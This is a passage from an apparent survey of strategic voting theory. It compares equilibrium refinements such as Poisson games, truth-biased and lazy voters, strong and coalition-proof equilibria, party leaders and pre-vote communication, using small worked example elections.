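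The differences between these rates matter to a voter choosing a ballot. Myerson's *Large Poisson Games* gives a general method for finding the rates. Under truthful voting in the divided election's proportions, the exponent for a tie between *a* and *c* is −0.0231*n*. For a tie for first between *a* and *b*, which also requires *c* to fall to their level, it is −0.0299*n*. At *n* = 1,000 the exponential terms differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, so voters can ignore the second tie, much as Myerson and Weber assumed. At *n* = 11 they differ by only 7 per cent. The results about which races matter therefore depend on taking a limit as the electorate grows, and a committee of eleven is far from that limit.

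*Voter coordination in elections* (Durand, Macé and Núñez, 2023) defines equilibrium by the voters' best replies as *n* goes to infinity. In three-candidate elections under plurality, any two candidates can share all the votes in some equilibrium, so the winner depends on which equilibrium voters reach. Under approval voting, a Condorcet winner always wins in at least one equilibrium, though other equilibria may elect someone else. If each voter must approve exactly two candidates, there is almost never an equilibrium.

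### Good candidates whom nobody votes for

Some of the remaining equilibria are bad for everybody. Myerson describes an election with four parties, one corrupt and one honest on each side of the left-right divide. About half the voters prefer each side, and all of them dislike corruption. If everyone votes for the corrupt party on their own side, a close race between the corrupt parties is likely and one involving an honest party is almost impossible. With 1,000 expected voters, the corrupt parties tie about 1.3 per cent of the time. A single ballot could bring an honest party level with the leaders only if each corrupt party got at most one vote, and the chance of that is below one in 10⁴⁰⁰. So even voters who care far more about corruption than about left and right vote for a corrupt party.

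Every voter would prefer another equilibrium, in which nobody votes for the corrupt parties. So random turnout removes an inefficient equilibrium when there are two candidates, but with four it can give voters a positive reason to stay in one. Myerson (2002), in *Comparison of scoring rules in Poisson voting games*, likewise finds that plurality rule can lead voters to disregard a candidate whom everybody likes.

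Myerson argued in 1999 that equilibria with tied trailing candidates are unstable, because the first candidate to fall behind loses all their supporters, but he conceded that no rigorous theory of stability yet supported the argument. In 2014 De Sinopoli, Meroni and Pimienta extended stability to Poisson games while keeping its basic properties. Stability still doesn't rule out the equilibria with corrupt parties, because voters in them strictly prefer the ballots they cast.

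Myerson suggests that history may keep voters in the corrupt equilibrium, because the honest parties are new and earlier elections were contests between the corrupt ones. People voting together for the first time have no such history to lead them to either equilibrium.

### When nobody knows how popular the candidates are

Voters in a Poisson game don't know who will turn up, but they all know the distribution of preferences. In a large electorate the random variation in turnout averages out, so voters can predict the vote shares almost exactly. Myatt argues that this leaves no real uncertainty in the model, so his own model makes voters unsure of the shares themselves.

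He considers a group of voters who all dislike *c* and must choose between *a* and *b*. Either *a* or *b* wins if it gets more than a fraction *γ* of the group's votes, and otherwise *c* wins. With the proportions of the divided election, *γ* is 5/6, because *c* has five votes for every six in the majority. Each voter's preference between *a* and *b* is the sum of a common component, which nobody observes, and a personal one. Voters estimate the common component from their own preference and from private information, such as the opinions of people they know.

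Write *d* for the logarithm of a voter's payoff from *a* divided by her payoff from *b*. She votes *a* if

*d + log(Pr[a is one vote short] / Pr[b is one vote short]) ≥ 0.*

As the electorate grows, the second term becomes a constant *k* times her estimate of *a*'s lead in popularity. Myatt proves that exactly one positive value of *k* is consistent with everyone else using the same rule. Only some voters desert their favourite, so coordination is partial. Voters switch in both directions because private information can be misleading.

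There is only one such equilibrium because the more strategically others vote, the less reason a voter has to do the same. When others respond strongly to their information, either *a* or *b* needs only a small lead in true popularity to reach *γ*. The situation in which one more ballot could elect *a* is then nearly the same as the one in which it could elect *b*. A voter with imperfect information can hardly tell which is more likely, so she may as well vote for her favourite.

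Myatt gets a unique equilibrium partly because he considers only equilibria in which all voters use the same rule, both candidates get votes, and raising a voter's estimate of a candidate's popularity never makes that voter switch to the other candidate. The profile in which everyone votes *a* regardless of what they know is still a Nash equilibrium. Myatt excludes it because voters would be ignoring their own information, and because even a slight wish to vote sincerely would break the equilibrium.

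The single remaining equilibrium may also be a bad one. If *a* and *b* are equally popular, switches in the two directions cancel out, the majority splits evenly and *c* wins. In a large electorate with the divided election's proportions, *a* must be well ahead of *b* to win. By Myatt's equations, with his figure for how much preferences vary, 58 per cent of the majority must favour *a* if each voter knows the preferences of 25 people, and 68 per cent if each knows those of five (counting herself in both cases). If everyone voted truthfully, *a* would need more than 83 per cent. In the altered election, where two thirds of the majority favour *a*, well-informed voters would elect *a* and poorly informed ones would narrowly fail to.

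Myatt's equilibrium is again a limit as the electorate grows, but a voter is much more likely to be pivotal than when shares are known. *Altruism and Voting* notes that when shares are uncertain, the chance of being pivotal falls in proportion to 1/*n*, not exponentially. Suppose a candidate's share is equally likely to be anything from 0.45 to 0.65. The chance of a tie is about one in 400 with 1,000 expected voters and about one in 4,000 with 10,000. When everybody knew the share was 0.55, the chances were one in 12,000 and less than one in 10²⁴.

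In real elections, voters seem to coordinate partially, rather than completely deserting the trailing candidate or leaving two candidates exactly tied for second. In the 1970 New York Senate election, the conservative James Buckley won with 38.8 per cent against two liberals, who got 36.8 and 24.3. The leading liberal, Richard Ottinger, needed 63.5 per cent of the liberal vote to win and got 60.2. Assuming that each voter knew 25 people's preferences, Myatt estimates that only 52.8 per cent of liberals favoured Ottinger and that the rest of his share came from strategic voting.

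For the British election of 1997, Myatt assumes that voters have much poorer information, equivalent to knowing the preferences of five people. The model then implies that the Conservatives lost 47 seats because of strategic voting, and that 26 per cent of voters with a reason to desert a third-placed party did so, compared with a survey-based estimate of 24.4 per cent. Myatt calls the exercise only indicative, which seems right, since he could choose how much the voters in the model knew.

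Voters can form these beliefs from their acquaintances alone, without an earlier election or a poll, so the model suits a vote that happens once. A published poll makes the model behave more like the older ones. If the poll is precise enough compared with private information, everyone knows which candidate everyone else thinks is ahead, and Myatt finds that revision then leads to complete coordination. Better public information can help a majority defeat *c*, but it can also make the choice between *a* and *b* depend on what the poll happened to report.

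### Doing without probabilities

Voters may be unable to assign probabilities to how the others will vote. Meir and colleagues assume only that voters share an estimate of the scores and regard every nearby result as possible. In the main version, a voter leaves her own ballot out of the estimate and regards a result as possible if adding or removing at most *r* ballots would produce it. Candidate *x* locally dominates *y* for her if voting for *x* is never worse than voting for *y* across these results and is sometimes better. In equilibrium, nobody votes for a locally dominated candidate. When *r* is zero, this is Nash equilibrium. When *r* equals the number of voters, it usually requires only that nobody vote for their worst candidate.

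The calculation is much easier than Myerson and Weber's. In the earlier example of 100 voters split 45, 40 and 15, a supporter of the third candidate will switch to whichever of the first two they prefer if they think the scores might be off by ten. Meir and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists when all voters have the same *r*. They also prove that voters who start truthfully and revise one at a time reach an equilibrium, with the same upper limit on switches as when they know the scores exactly. The proof holds for any fixed electorate and does not require the number of voters to approach infinity.

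In the unanimous election, doubt about a single ballot is enough to make voting *a* locally dominate voting *b*, if ties go to *a* or are broken by lottery. But the doubt required grows with the number of voters. If 100 voters all prefer *a* and all expect *b* to get every vote, each must doubt nearly all of those votes to have a reason to switch.

Suppose, as Meir and colleagues do, that ties in the divided election go to the candidate who comes first alphabetically, and that the estimate is the truthful count of three votes for *a*, three for *b* and five for *c*. At *r* = 0 nobody switches and *c* wins. At *r* = 1 a supporter of *a*, leaving out her own ballot, counts two votes for *a* and three for *b*, and only *b* is close enough for her to help. She wants to switch to *b*, and each supporter of *b* likewise wants to switch to *a*. If they revise in turn, the first to switch decides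 which candidate the majority supports. If they vote once, at the same time, all six switch and *c* wins. At *r* = 2 or more, each voter's favourite seems able to win, so everyone stays truthful and *c* wins.

Meir and colleagues' simulations found the same rise and fall. They drew 200 elections from each of 108 distributions of preferences and ran the revisions 100 times for each election. Strategic voting was most common at middling values of *r*, where two candidates ended up with more than three quarters of the votes and winners were usually better by several measures, including how often they were Condorcet winners. From random starting ballots, 75 to 85 per cent of runs near that level of uncertainty elected the same candidate. When *r* varied between voters, votes were about as concentrated, but a few people still voted for minor candidates, as they do in real elections. All this evidence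 comes from repeated revision, however, and the divided election shows how differently the same voters can fare with one simultaneous ballot.

Later research has mostly varied the assumptions about what voters regard as possible. *On Condorcet’s Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) places local dominance among several models that replace true pivot probabilities with something simpler. Surugue and Destercke's 2026 model uses ranges of probabilities, which puts it between local dominance and a full probabilistic theory.

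None of these variations supplies the estimate itself. For a simultaneous vote, Meir and colleagues suggest that it comes from a poll or from knowing the other voters. People with neither would have to treat every vote count as possible, so local dominance would give them no more guidance than ordinary dominance.

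## Small preferences for honesty or for staying home

A voter who knows that her ballot cannot change the result may still prefer to vote honestly or to stay home. This preference can be far too weak to sway her in a close race, but it can still determine what she does otherwise. Many bad equilibria exist only because voters are indifferent, so a very weak preference can remove them, even if nobody makes mistakes or is uncertain about the vote count.

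### Two small bonuses

With *uᵢ(b)* still standing for voter *i*'s payoff from the result, a truth-biased voter gets a small bonus ε for a truthful ballot:

*Uᵢ(b) = uᵢ(b) + ε* if *bᵢ* is truthful, and *Uᵢ(b) = uᵢ(b)* if it is not.

A lazy voter may abstain, and gets the bonus for doing so:

*Uᵢ(b) = uᵢ(b) + ε* if *i* abstains, and *Uᵢ(b) = uᵢ(b)* if *i* votes.

In both cases ε is smaller than the gain from any improvement in the result, so a voter will always lie or go to the polls if doing so improves the result.

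Either bonus removes the bad equilibrium in the unanimous election. If all three vote *b*, a truth-biased voter switches to *a* and a lazy one stays home. With truth bias, the only remaining equilibrium is for all three to vote *a*.

### Counting what honesty removes

Thompson, Lev and colleagues measured the effect in *Empirical Analysis of Plurality Election Equilibria* (2013) by generating 1,000 plurality elections on a computer, each with ten voters, five candidates and random rankings. A voter's payoff ranged from 5 if her favourite won to 1 if her last choice won, plus a bonus of one millionth for voting honestly. Without the bonus, each election had over a million equilibria in which nobody randomises, and deleting dominated ballots still left more than 100,000. With the bonus, no election had more than 30, and the median was three.

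The surviving equilibria were also better on average. The candidate who would win a truthful vote won in 22 per cent of equilibria without the bonus and 42 per cent with it. The bonus ruled out the result with the lowest total payoff in 93 per cent of elections, but it also ruled out the best result in 30 per cent. Even with truth bias, only 4.4 per cent of elections had just one possible result.

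Thompson and colleagues also studied 50 elections in which voters knew only how likely each ranking was. This uncertainty had already eliminated most of the equilibria that the bonus would otherwise have removed. In 76 per cent of these elections, the bonus removed exactly five equilibria, the ones in which everybody votes for the same candidate whatever their preferences.

### Who lies, and how many

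Obraztsova, Markakis and Thompson, in *Plurality Voting with Truth-Biased Agents*, described the remaining equilibria when a fixed order breaks ties. Everyone who lies votes for the winner, because lying to support a loser achieves nothing. The winner also gets just enough votes to win, because with votes to spare, no liar would be pivotal and each would go back to voting for her favourite. Elkind, Markakis and colleagues (2014), in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting*, extended the analysis to ties broken at random.

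Under their conditions, the divided election has exactly three equilibria in which nobody randomises, down from at least 48,249. One is the truthful profile, in which *c* wins and no member of the majority is pivotal, so only the preference for honesty affects how they vote. In the other two, all six majority voters back *a*, or all six back *b*, and every liar has a reason to keep lying because their vote is pivotal. The 19 untruthful ways of splitting the majority three and three are no longer equilibria. Any of the three candidates can still win, and truth bias gives no reason to prefer one equilibrium to another.

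In the altered version, where the truthful count is four, two and five, *c* can no longer win because either of *b*'s supporters would switch votes to force a tie.

The requirement that the winner get just enough votes is hard to meet in larger electorates. Suppose 450 people support *c*, 300 support *a* and 250 support *b*, and the last two groups all rank *c* last. For *a* to win in equilibrium, exactly 151 of *b*'s supporters must vote for *a*, which gives *a* 451 votes. If 152 do, none of them is pivotal and each would rather vote honestly. The other 99 must vote for *b*, though nothing distinguishes them from the 151. People who vote once, without talking to each other, have no way to arrange this split. The truthful profile requires no coordination, so in practice truth bias favours that profile, in which *c* wins.

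In the three-issue referendum, truth bias leaves exactly the 64 truthful profiles as equilibria, including the one that rejects all three issues. Voter 1 earns the same bonus from 100 as from 111, since both agree with her goal. The bonus also did little to reduce the number of equilibria under approval voting, where Thompson and colleagues still found more than 200,000 per election. They attribute this to voters' freedom to choose how many candidates to approve.

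### When everyone would rather stay home

Desmedt and Elkind (2010), in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions*, characterised the equilibria of lazy voters when a lottery settles ties and nobody randomises. A candidate can win outright only if every voter ranks that candidate first, and then exactly one person votes. Otherwise, there is an exact tie and nobody abstains. Each voter backs her favourite among the tied candidates and prefers the lottery to a certain win for any other tied candidate. Elkind and colleagues corrected the theorem for elections with few voters. If the only two voters both rank *x* first, one voting *y* and the other *z* would be an equilibrium under the original theorem, although either would do better by voting *x*.

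In the unanimous election, then, one person votes *a* and the other two stay home. That is a good result, but there are three such equilibria, one for each possible voter. If the voters can't agree on who votes, each can vote *a* with the same probability *p* and otherwise stay home. Suppose that a lottery picks the winner if nobody votes, and that electing *a* is worth 1 and electing *b* is worth 0. Then *p* must satisfy (1 − *p*)²/2 = ε. If ε is 0.01, each person votes about 86 per cent of the time, and *b* wins about once in 700 elections.

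The divided election has no equilibrium of this kind unless voters randomise. Suppose six vote *a* and five vote *c*. The supporters of *c* will lose, so each would rather stay home. Once they all do, one vote is enough to elect *a*, and the rest of the majority would rather stay home too. Then a single supporter of *c* can force a tie by turning out. The eleven votes can't be split evenly in a tie either, because eleven is prime and there are only three candidates. Desmedt and Elkind note that for random preferences and a fixed number of candidates, the chance that such an equilibrium exists goes to zero as the electorate grows.

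Laziness works best where truth bias fails. Suppose voters in the referendum can leave issues blank, each blank earns a small bonus, and a majority of the marks on an issue decides it. Voter 1 then marks only issue 1, voter 2 only issue 2 and voter 3 only issue 3, and each issue passes by one vote to none. This is the only equilibrium, because nobody will vote on an issue she doesn't care about. The result depends on letting voters leave individual issues blank. If they must either fill in the whole ballot or abstain entirely, voter 1 may stay home while the others vote 010 and 001. Issue 1 then fails, issues 2 and 3 are tied, and no voter can do better by deviating alone.

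### When voting has a real cost

De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni (2005), in *On Asymmetric Behaviors if Voting Is Costly*, let each voter's cost of voting be any positive amount, not just a tiny one. They argue that Nash equilibrium, without any refinement, is adequate for elections with such costs.

They also prove that in any equilibrium where nobody randomises, two people who vote and rank the candidates the same way choose the same candidate. Anyone who votes despite a small preference for staying home must be able to affect the result. If the two backed different candidates, at least one of them could elect someone she prefers by switching to the other's candidate.

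This can fail once some voters randomise. In an example with nine voters, two have the same preferences. They value the candidates *A*, *B* and *C* at 13, 10 and 0, and voting lowers each one's payoff by 0.01. One always votes *A* and the other always votes *B*. The first can count on three certain votes for *B* from the other voters, enough to keep *C* from winning outright, so she can risk voting *A*. The second can count on only two, so she has to vote *B* herself to keep *C* from winning outright. Each is doing the best she can given the other's vote.

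### Whose small preference?

Neither bonus requires voters to have met before, which is an advantage over learning. The assumption about honesty is also modest. Thompson and colleagues call it a good model of reality, though experiments are needed to find out how people behave when they lose nothing by being honest.

But a voter who is honest only when she can't change the result has to know when she can't change it. In the divided election, a supporter of *b* should be honest if the rest of the majority is split and should vote *a* if the other five are all voting *a*. The bonus doesn't help her work out which situation she is in. Meir and colleagues adapt the idea to voters who have only a rough estimate of the scores, and who are honest or abstain when they do not see themselves as pivotal. The standard models are the special case in which the estimate is exact, but voters still need some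 way to get the estimate, whether it is rough or exact.

Another fair objection is that the bonus changes the game. Thompson and colleagues concede this, but point out that when ε is small enough, the new equilibria are just the original game's equilibria in which only pivotal voters lie. On that reading, truth bias is a refinement like any other. But many different small preferences would qualify as refinements, and they select different equilibria.

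Elkind and colleagues give an election with four voters in which truth-biased voters and lazy voters elect different winners. One voter ranks the candidates *y, z, x* and three rank them *z, y, x*, and ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. If the voters are truth-biased, *z* wins three to one. If they are lazy, *y*'s supporter votes alone in the only equilibrium. Any one of the others could force a tie by voting, but *y* would win it.

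The small preference could also be for party loyalty. Bolle (2017), in *Simultaneous and Sequential Voting under General Decision Rules*, builds on results by Groseclose and Milyo to study members who face a penalty for defying their party. In a committee of seven, suppose five members belong to the governing party, which backs a bill that all five privately oppose. The two opposition members privately want the bill but are under orders to vote against it. In the only equilibrium without randomising, everybody obeys and the bill passes five to two. No single member can change that result, so even a tiny penalty is enough to make each of them obey. If the same seven people had a small preference for honesty instead, they would reject the bill five to two.

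In the referendum, slight goodwill among voters would help more than a slight preference for honesty. If each voter slightly preferred the others to get their issues too, only 27 of the 64 truthful profiles would remain equilibria, and all three issues pass in every one of them. If each voter slightly preferred the others not to get their issues, the profile that rejects all three would remain an equilibrium.

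A small preference for honesty may also have to be weighed against a small chance of mistakes. In the divided election with *v* at one half, the chance of mistakes gave a supporter of *a* a slight reason to vote *b*. If one ballot in a thousand goes to each wrong candidate, she gains about 0.0005 by voting *b*. She votes *a* only if her bonus for honesty is larger than that. Her vote therefore can't be predicted from the assumption that the bonus and the chance of mistakes are both negligible.

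None of these bonuses helps when voters already have a strict reason to vote badly. In the earlier election, four people share a favourite but split two and two between their second choices. Whether they are truth-biased or lazy, they can remain in an equilibrium where their shared favourite gets no votes.

### When no equilibrium is left

Truth bias can also remove every equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Thompson and colleagues credit this discovery to a 2010 presentation by Dutta and Laslier, *Costless honesty in voting*, which showed that it can happen with an odd number of voters, at least five. A small example has two voters who rank *w* first and three others:

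| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 3 | *x* | *y* | *w* | *z* |
| Voter 4 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |
| Voter 5 | *z* | *x* | *w* | *y* |

If everybody votes honestly, *w* wins with two votes, and voter 3 would rather vote for *y* and force a tie. If she does, voter 5, who likes *y* least, would rather vote for *w* and break the tie. But then *w* wins whatever voter 3 does, so she would rather go back to her honest vote for *x*. By Elkind and colleagues' conditions, no other profile is an equilibrium either.

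In Thompson and colleagues' elections with ten voters, this happened only 1.1 per cent of the time, but it was much more common when the number of voters was odd. It is less likely in large electorates, because the leader of a truthful vote is usually at least two votes ahead, which makes truthful voting an equilibrium. Elkind and colleagues proved that deciding whether any equilibrium exists is NP-complete for truth-biased voters under all three tie-breaking rules they studied. For lazy voters, the problem is NP-complete when ties are broken at random and easy when they are broken by a fixed order.

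### Voting one at a time

A more drastic change to the game is to let people vote in turn, each seeing the earlier ballots. Theorists solve such a game by backward induction. They find the last voter's best ballot after every possible history, then the second-to-last voter's best ballot given how the last will respond, and so on back to the first. If voters are lazy and never indifferent between results, this always gives a single result. Desmedt and Elkind show that with two candidates the majority's choice wins, and Bolle's seven committee members would reject the bill if they voted by roll call. With three candidates, the Condorcet winner can lose. In one election with seven voters, backward induction leads to a tie between the other two candidates, and one voter votes for her own last choice. Finding the winner also seems to be very hard. Elkind (2026), in *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibria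 of Plurality Voting with Abstention*, used a construction proposed by the AI model Astra to prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete if each voter may choose only among a given number of her top candidates. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The case in which voters may choose any candidate is still open.

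## Voters who choose together or by a shared principle

Suppose four voters share a favourite, *a*, but two vote for their second choice, *b*, and the other two vote for theirs, *c*. Allowing for rare mistakes, or for small preferences for honesty or staying home, does not rule out this equilibrium. But if one voter from each side switches to *a* at the same time, *a* wins with two votes, against one each for *b* and *c*.

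Nash equilibrium considers only what one voter could gain by changing their vote alone, so it ignores changes that several voters could make together. On one view, this is the only reason inefficient equilibria survive, and the remedy is to consider what groups could gain as well.

### When no group can gain

A profile is a strong equilibrium if no group of voters could all get a better result by changing their ballots while everyone else's stay the same. In symbols, there is no group *S* with new ballots *b′ₛ* such that

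*uᵢ(b′ₛ, b₋ₛ) > uᵢ(b)* for every *i* in *S*.

A group may have just one member, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

In the unanimous election, any two voters can elect *a* by switching together, so the profile in which all three vote *b* is not strong. In the three-issue referendum, voters 1 and 2 can pass issues 1 and 2 by both voting 110, even if voter 3 changes nothing. So the profile that rejects everything isn't strong either, though dominance, trembles and a preference for honesty could not rule it out.

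Some inefficient equilibria survive even when voters can move together. Of the referendum's 64 truthful profiles, 54 are strong, and in 27 of those only two issues pass. Suppose issue 3 fails. Voter 3 can't rescue it alone. The other two voters could help without losing anything, but they already have what they want, and the definition counts only groups in which everyone gains. If it also counted groups in which somebody gains and nobody loses, only the 27 profiles in which all three issues pass would be strong. The inefficient equilibria therefore survive unless voters will also help others when they gain nothing themselves.

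Strong equilibrium dates from 1959 and was first applied to repeated play. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, applies it to a supergame, meaning an endlessly repeated game in which each player cares about the average payoff. A strong equilibrium there represents a steady state that no group wants to leave. A group has time to discover over a long series that it could do better, but something else has to bring the group together in a single vote.

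### Why six votes for *a* are not enough

In the divided election, *a* wins if its three supporters and *b*'s three supporters all vote for *a*, but this equilibrium isn't strong. *b*'s supporters and the two *c*-supporters who rank *a* last all prefer *b* to *a*. If these five voters all vote for *b*, it wins with five votes, against three each for *a* and *c*.

To be safe from this, *a* needs votes from the other side. Suppose the three *c*-supporters who rank *a* second also vote for it, so that *a* has nine votes and *c* has two. If the five voters who prefer *b* to *a* all switch to *b*, *a* still has six votes, and the same is true if the five who prefer *c* to *a* all vote for *c*. Nobody in this profile votes for their worst candidate, and the profile is a strong equilibrium if a fixed order settles ties.

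When a lottery settles ties, as in the earlier sections, this profile is strong only if *v*, the value of a second choice, is at least one half. If *v* is lower, the eight voters who don't rank *a* first can split four and four between *b* and *c*, and each of them prefers the resulting lottery to *a*. In that case no other profile is strong either, unless voters randomise.

The strong equilibrium in the divided election also requires pointless ballots, although strong equilibrium rules them out in the unanimous election. Three people who want *c* vote for *a*, which they are willing to do only because their votes make no difference. If one of them thought mistakes might leave *a* and *c* tied, she would vote for *c* instead.

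### Condorcet winners and majority cycles

Sertel and Sanver (2004), in *Strong equilibrium outcomes of voting games are the generalized Condorcet winners*, show that *a*'s success is an instance of a general result. If the number of voters is odd and a fixed order settles ties, the candidates who can win in a strong equilibrium under plurality, plurality with a runoff, or the single transferable vote are exactly the Condorcet winners. None of these rules always elects the Condorcet winner when people vote truthfully, so strategic groups elect that candidate more reliably than honest individuals do.

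If everybody votes for a Condorcet winner, any group that prefers a rival is a minority and can't outvote the rest. But if a majority prefers some rival to the current winner, its members can elect that rival by all voting for it.

For other rules, Sertel and Sanver generalize the Condorcet winner. A candidate is a *q*-Condorcet winner if no rival is preferred to them by *q* or more voters, so the test is stricter when *q* is smaller. With an odd number of voters, an ordinary Condorcet winner is the case where *q* is a bare majority. For any rule that treats voters alike and elects any candidate whom everybody ranks first, Sertel and Sanver give two values of *q*. Every candidate who meets the stricter test can win in a strong equilibrium, and no candidate who fails the looser test can.

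Under Borda, with eleven voters and three candidates, the two values are four and six. In the divided election, only *a* passes the looser test, but it fails the stricter one because five voters prefer *b*. So by the theorem, only *a* can win in a strong equilibrium under Borda, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can. *Voting games of resolute social choice correspondences*, by Ertemel, Kutlu and Sanver, extends this kind of result to rules that choose a set of compatible outcomes.

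When there is no Condorcet winner, plurality has no strong equilibrium. For example, suppose three voters rank the candidates *a, b, c*; *b, c, a*; and *c, a, b*. Two of them prefer *c* to *a*, two prefer *a* to *b*, and two prefer *b* to *c*. Whoever wins, two voters prefer the same other candidate and can elect that candidate by voting together. A *q*-Condorcet winner is guaranteed to exist only if *q* exceeds two thirds of the electorate with three candidates and four fifths with five, well above the simple majority that is enough to elect a candidate under plurality.

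Sertel and Sanver motivate their question with a story about Rowland Hill, whose pupils elected a committee by standing next to the boy they liked best. The boys soon saw that some candidates had more supporters than they needed and others had no chance, so they moved to other candidates. If the procedure were used to elect one person, it could stop only at a strong equilibrium. But Hill's pupils could see where everyone was standing and change places, which voters marking ballots at the same time can't do.

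### Deviations that fall apart

Two of the five voters who could replace *a* with *b* in the divided election like *c* best. Once *b*'s supporters have agreed to vote for *b*, these two can go back to *c*, which then wins with five votes to three each for *a* and *b*. The supporters of *b* should expect this and refuse the deal.

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider players who can talk freely but can't make binding agreements, so any agreement has to be one its members want to keep. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, define the concept in steps. Any change by a single player counts as self-enforcing. A change by a larger group is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it could gain by a further self-enforcing change. A coalition-proof equilibrium is a profile from which no group has a self-enforcing change that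 benefits all its members.

This test still removes the bad profiles in the unanimous election, the referendum and the election with the shared favourite, because everyone who switches gets their best possible result and has no reason to switch again. It also removes all 20 equilibria of the divided election in which the majority splits three and three and *c* wins. In each, the three voters choosing *b* can move to *a* together, and if any of them went back, *c* would tie or win.

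Six votes for *a* and six votes for *b* are both coalition-proof. Any group that could gain by leaving either profile without randomising needs help from someone who would rather return to *c*. So in this election coalition-proofness rules out the Condorcet loser and leaves the majority's two candidates. An argument from self-interest seems unable to narrow the choice much further.

In other cases the test can be too lenient. Sertel and Sanver give an example with three voters who rank the candidates *x, y, z*; *y, x, z*; and *z, x, y*, with ties going to *z*. All three vote *y*, although *x* is the Condorcet winner. The first and third voters could elect *x* if both switched to it, but once the first had switched, the third would do better to vote *z*, because *z* would win the three-way tie. The outcome *y* passes the test because the first voter can't trust the third to vote *x*.

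A coalition-proof equilibrium may also fail to exist. In an example from Moreno and Wooders, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, the first two each win a penny from the third. Otherwise, the first two each pay the third a penny. In every equilibrium, the first two can do better by switching together. The only stable agreement is that those two toss a single coin and both follow it, so that they always match and the third can't predict their choice.

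Moreno and Wooders therefore allow agreements to include shared randomisation. The majority in the divided election could also toss a coin and all vote *a* on heads and *b* on tails. Nobody would want to break the agreement after the toss, and both halves of the majority would have the same chance of getting their favourite. They would have to communicate before the vote.

### Groups with leaders

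In real elections, parties and campaign groups do much of this coordinating. Messner and Polborn add leaders who play this role to their model, in which each vote has a small chance of not being counted. Voters who rank the candidates the same way have a leader who shares their ranking, and they vote for the candidate the leader recommends. A set of recommendations is a "robust political equilibrium" if it meets two conditions. First, each leader's recommendation must be the limit of best choices as the chance that a vote goes uncounted falls to zero. Second, if several leaders could all gain by changing their recommendations together, some of them must then be able to gain by changing again.

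Their two-candidate result needs only the first test. The proof assumes that every possible ranking is held by at least one voter. This is likely in a big electorate but false in the divided election, where nobody ranks *c* second.

With three candidates, the second test usually settles who wins. Much depends on what Messner and Polborn call a strategic majority. A candidate has one if more people rank that candidate first than prefer any given rival to them. In one of their examples with 100 voters, 48 rank *a* first, 40 prefer *b* to *a* and 42 prefer *c* to *a*. So *a* has a strategic majority without having an absolute one. Such a candidate always wins. The other cases depend on which candidate has the most first choices:

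| Situation without a strategic majority | Who can win |
|---|---|
| Majority cycle | Only the candidate who beats the one with the most first choices |
| The candidate with the most first choices is the Condorcet loser | Either of the other two |
| That candidate is neither Condorcet winner nor Condorcet loser, and a Condorcet winner exists | Only the Condorcet winner |
| That candidate is the Condorcet winner and has more first choices than the number who prefer one of the rivals | Only the Condorcet winner |
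| That candidate is the Condorcet winner but falls short of this against both rivals | No equilibrium |

This approach gives an answer for cycles, where strong equilibrium gives none. Suppose *a* has the most first choices, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*. Surprisingly, *c* wins. To replace *c* with *b*, the supporters of *b* would need votes from some of *a*'s supporters. But if *b*'s supporters voted for *b*, those supporters of *a* would switch back to *a*, which would win because its supporters are the largest group. *a* loses because other voters can't trust its supporters to keep such an agreement.

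The divided election belongs in the second row of the table, and checking the four groups directly confirms that either *a* or *b* can win even though two rankings are missing. The truthful profile is not an equilibrium, because the leader of *b*'s supporters can defeat *c* without help by moving three votes to *a*.

That gives a leader a lot of power, and it matters that leaders move whole groups. In another of Messner and Polborn's examples, 40 voters on the left rank the candidates left, moderate, right; 16 moderates rank them moderate, left, right; and 44 voters on the right rank them right, moderate, left. The moderate is the Condorcet winner, yet the left candidate can also win in equilibrium, with the moderates' votes. If the right offered to back the moderate, the moderates wouldn't trust the offer, because once they stopped voting for the left candidate, the right would win by voting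 for its own.

Individual voters could get around this. If only 11 of the moderates joined the 44 on the right, the left would keep 45 votes, so the right couldn't win by cheating and the moderate would be elected. Messner and Polborn think this is too much to expect. All the moderates would have to know that only 11 of them were to switch, and the other five would have to keep voting for a candidate they no longer wanted. Their objection seems right for a mass election but less so for a committee.

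### Talking before the vote

Coalition-proofness describes which agreements voters would keep, but not how they reach them, which would usually require talking. If the ballot is secret, nobody can check afterwards who kept their word, so unless voters can make enforceable payments, a promise is credible only to the extent that the voter making it has an interest in keeping it.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) criticise economists for assuming in some work that talk leads to efficient equilibria and in other work that nobody ever believes it. They think both assumptions are wrong, and the evidence from the small elections supports their view.

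In the unanimous election, a voter who announces that she will vote *a* has no reason to lie. In the referendum, voter 1 can promise to vote yes on issues 2 and 3. She is equally well off whether she keeps the promise or breaks it, so a very slight preference for keeping her word is enough to make her keep it.

The election with the shared favourite is harder. Suppose one *b*-voter and one *c*-voter are considering a switch to *a*, and both know that the other two voters will stay where they are. With payoffs of 1, *v* and 0 for first, second and last choice, they face this game, where the *b*-voter's payoff comes first:

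| | *c*-voter switches to *a* | *c*-voter stays with *c* |
|---|---|---|
| *b*-voter switches to *a* | 1, 1 | 0, *v* |
| *b*-voter stays with *b* | *v*, 0 | *v*/2, *v*/2 |

The *b*-voter and the *c*-voter would both like to switch to *a* together. But a *b*-voter who intends to keep voting *b* also wants the *c*-voter to switch, since *b* then wins outright. She would therefore say "I'll vote *a*" whatever she intended to do, and the *c*-voter learns nothing from hearing it.

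Aumann made this argument about a similar game. According to *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, which tests his conjecture experimentally, Farrell and Rabin agree with the logic but suspect that talk will produce the efficient result anyway. Experiments in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 2001) suggest that talk moves people towards the better equilibrium, though how well it works depends on the payoffs.

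Timing may also matter. Schlag and Vida (2020), in *Believing When Credible*, assume that listeners believe a message whenever they can, and find that credibility depends on when the conversation takes place. The *b*-voter suggests why. If she hasn't voted yet and expects to be believed when she announces a vote for *a*, switching to *a* is her best choice, so she has a reason to do what she announced. If she has already posted a ballot for *b*, the announcement can't change her vote, and she has every reason to lie.

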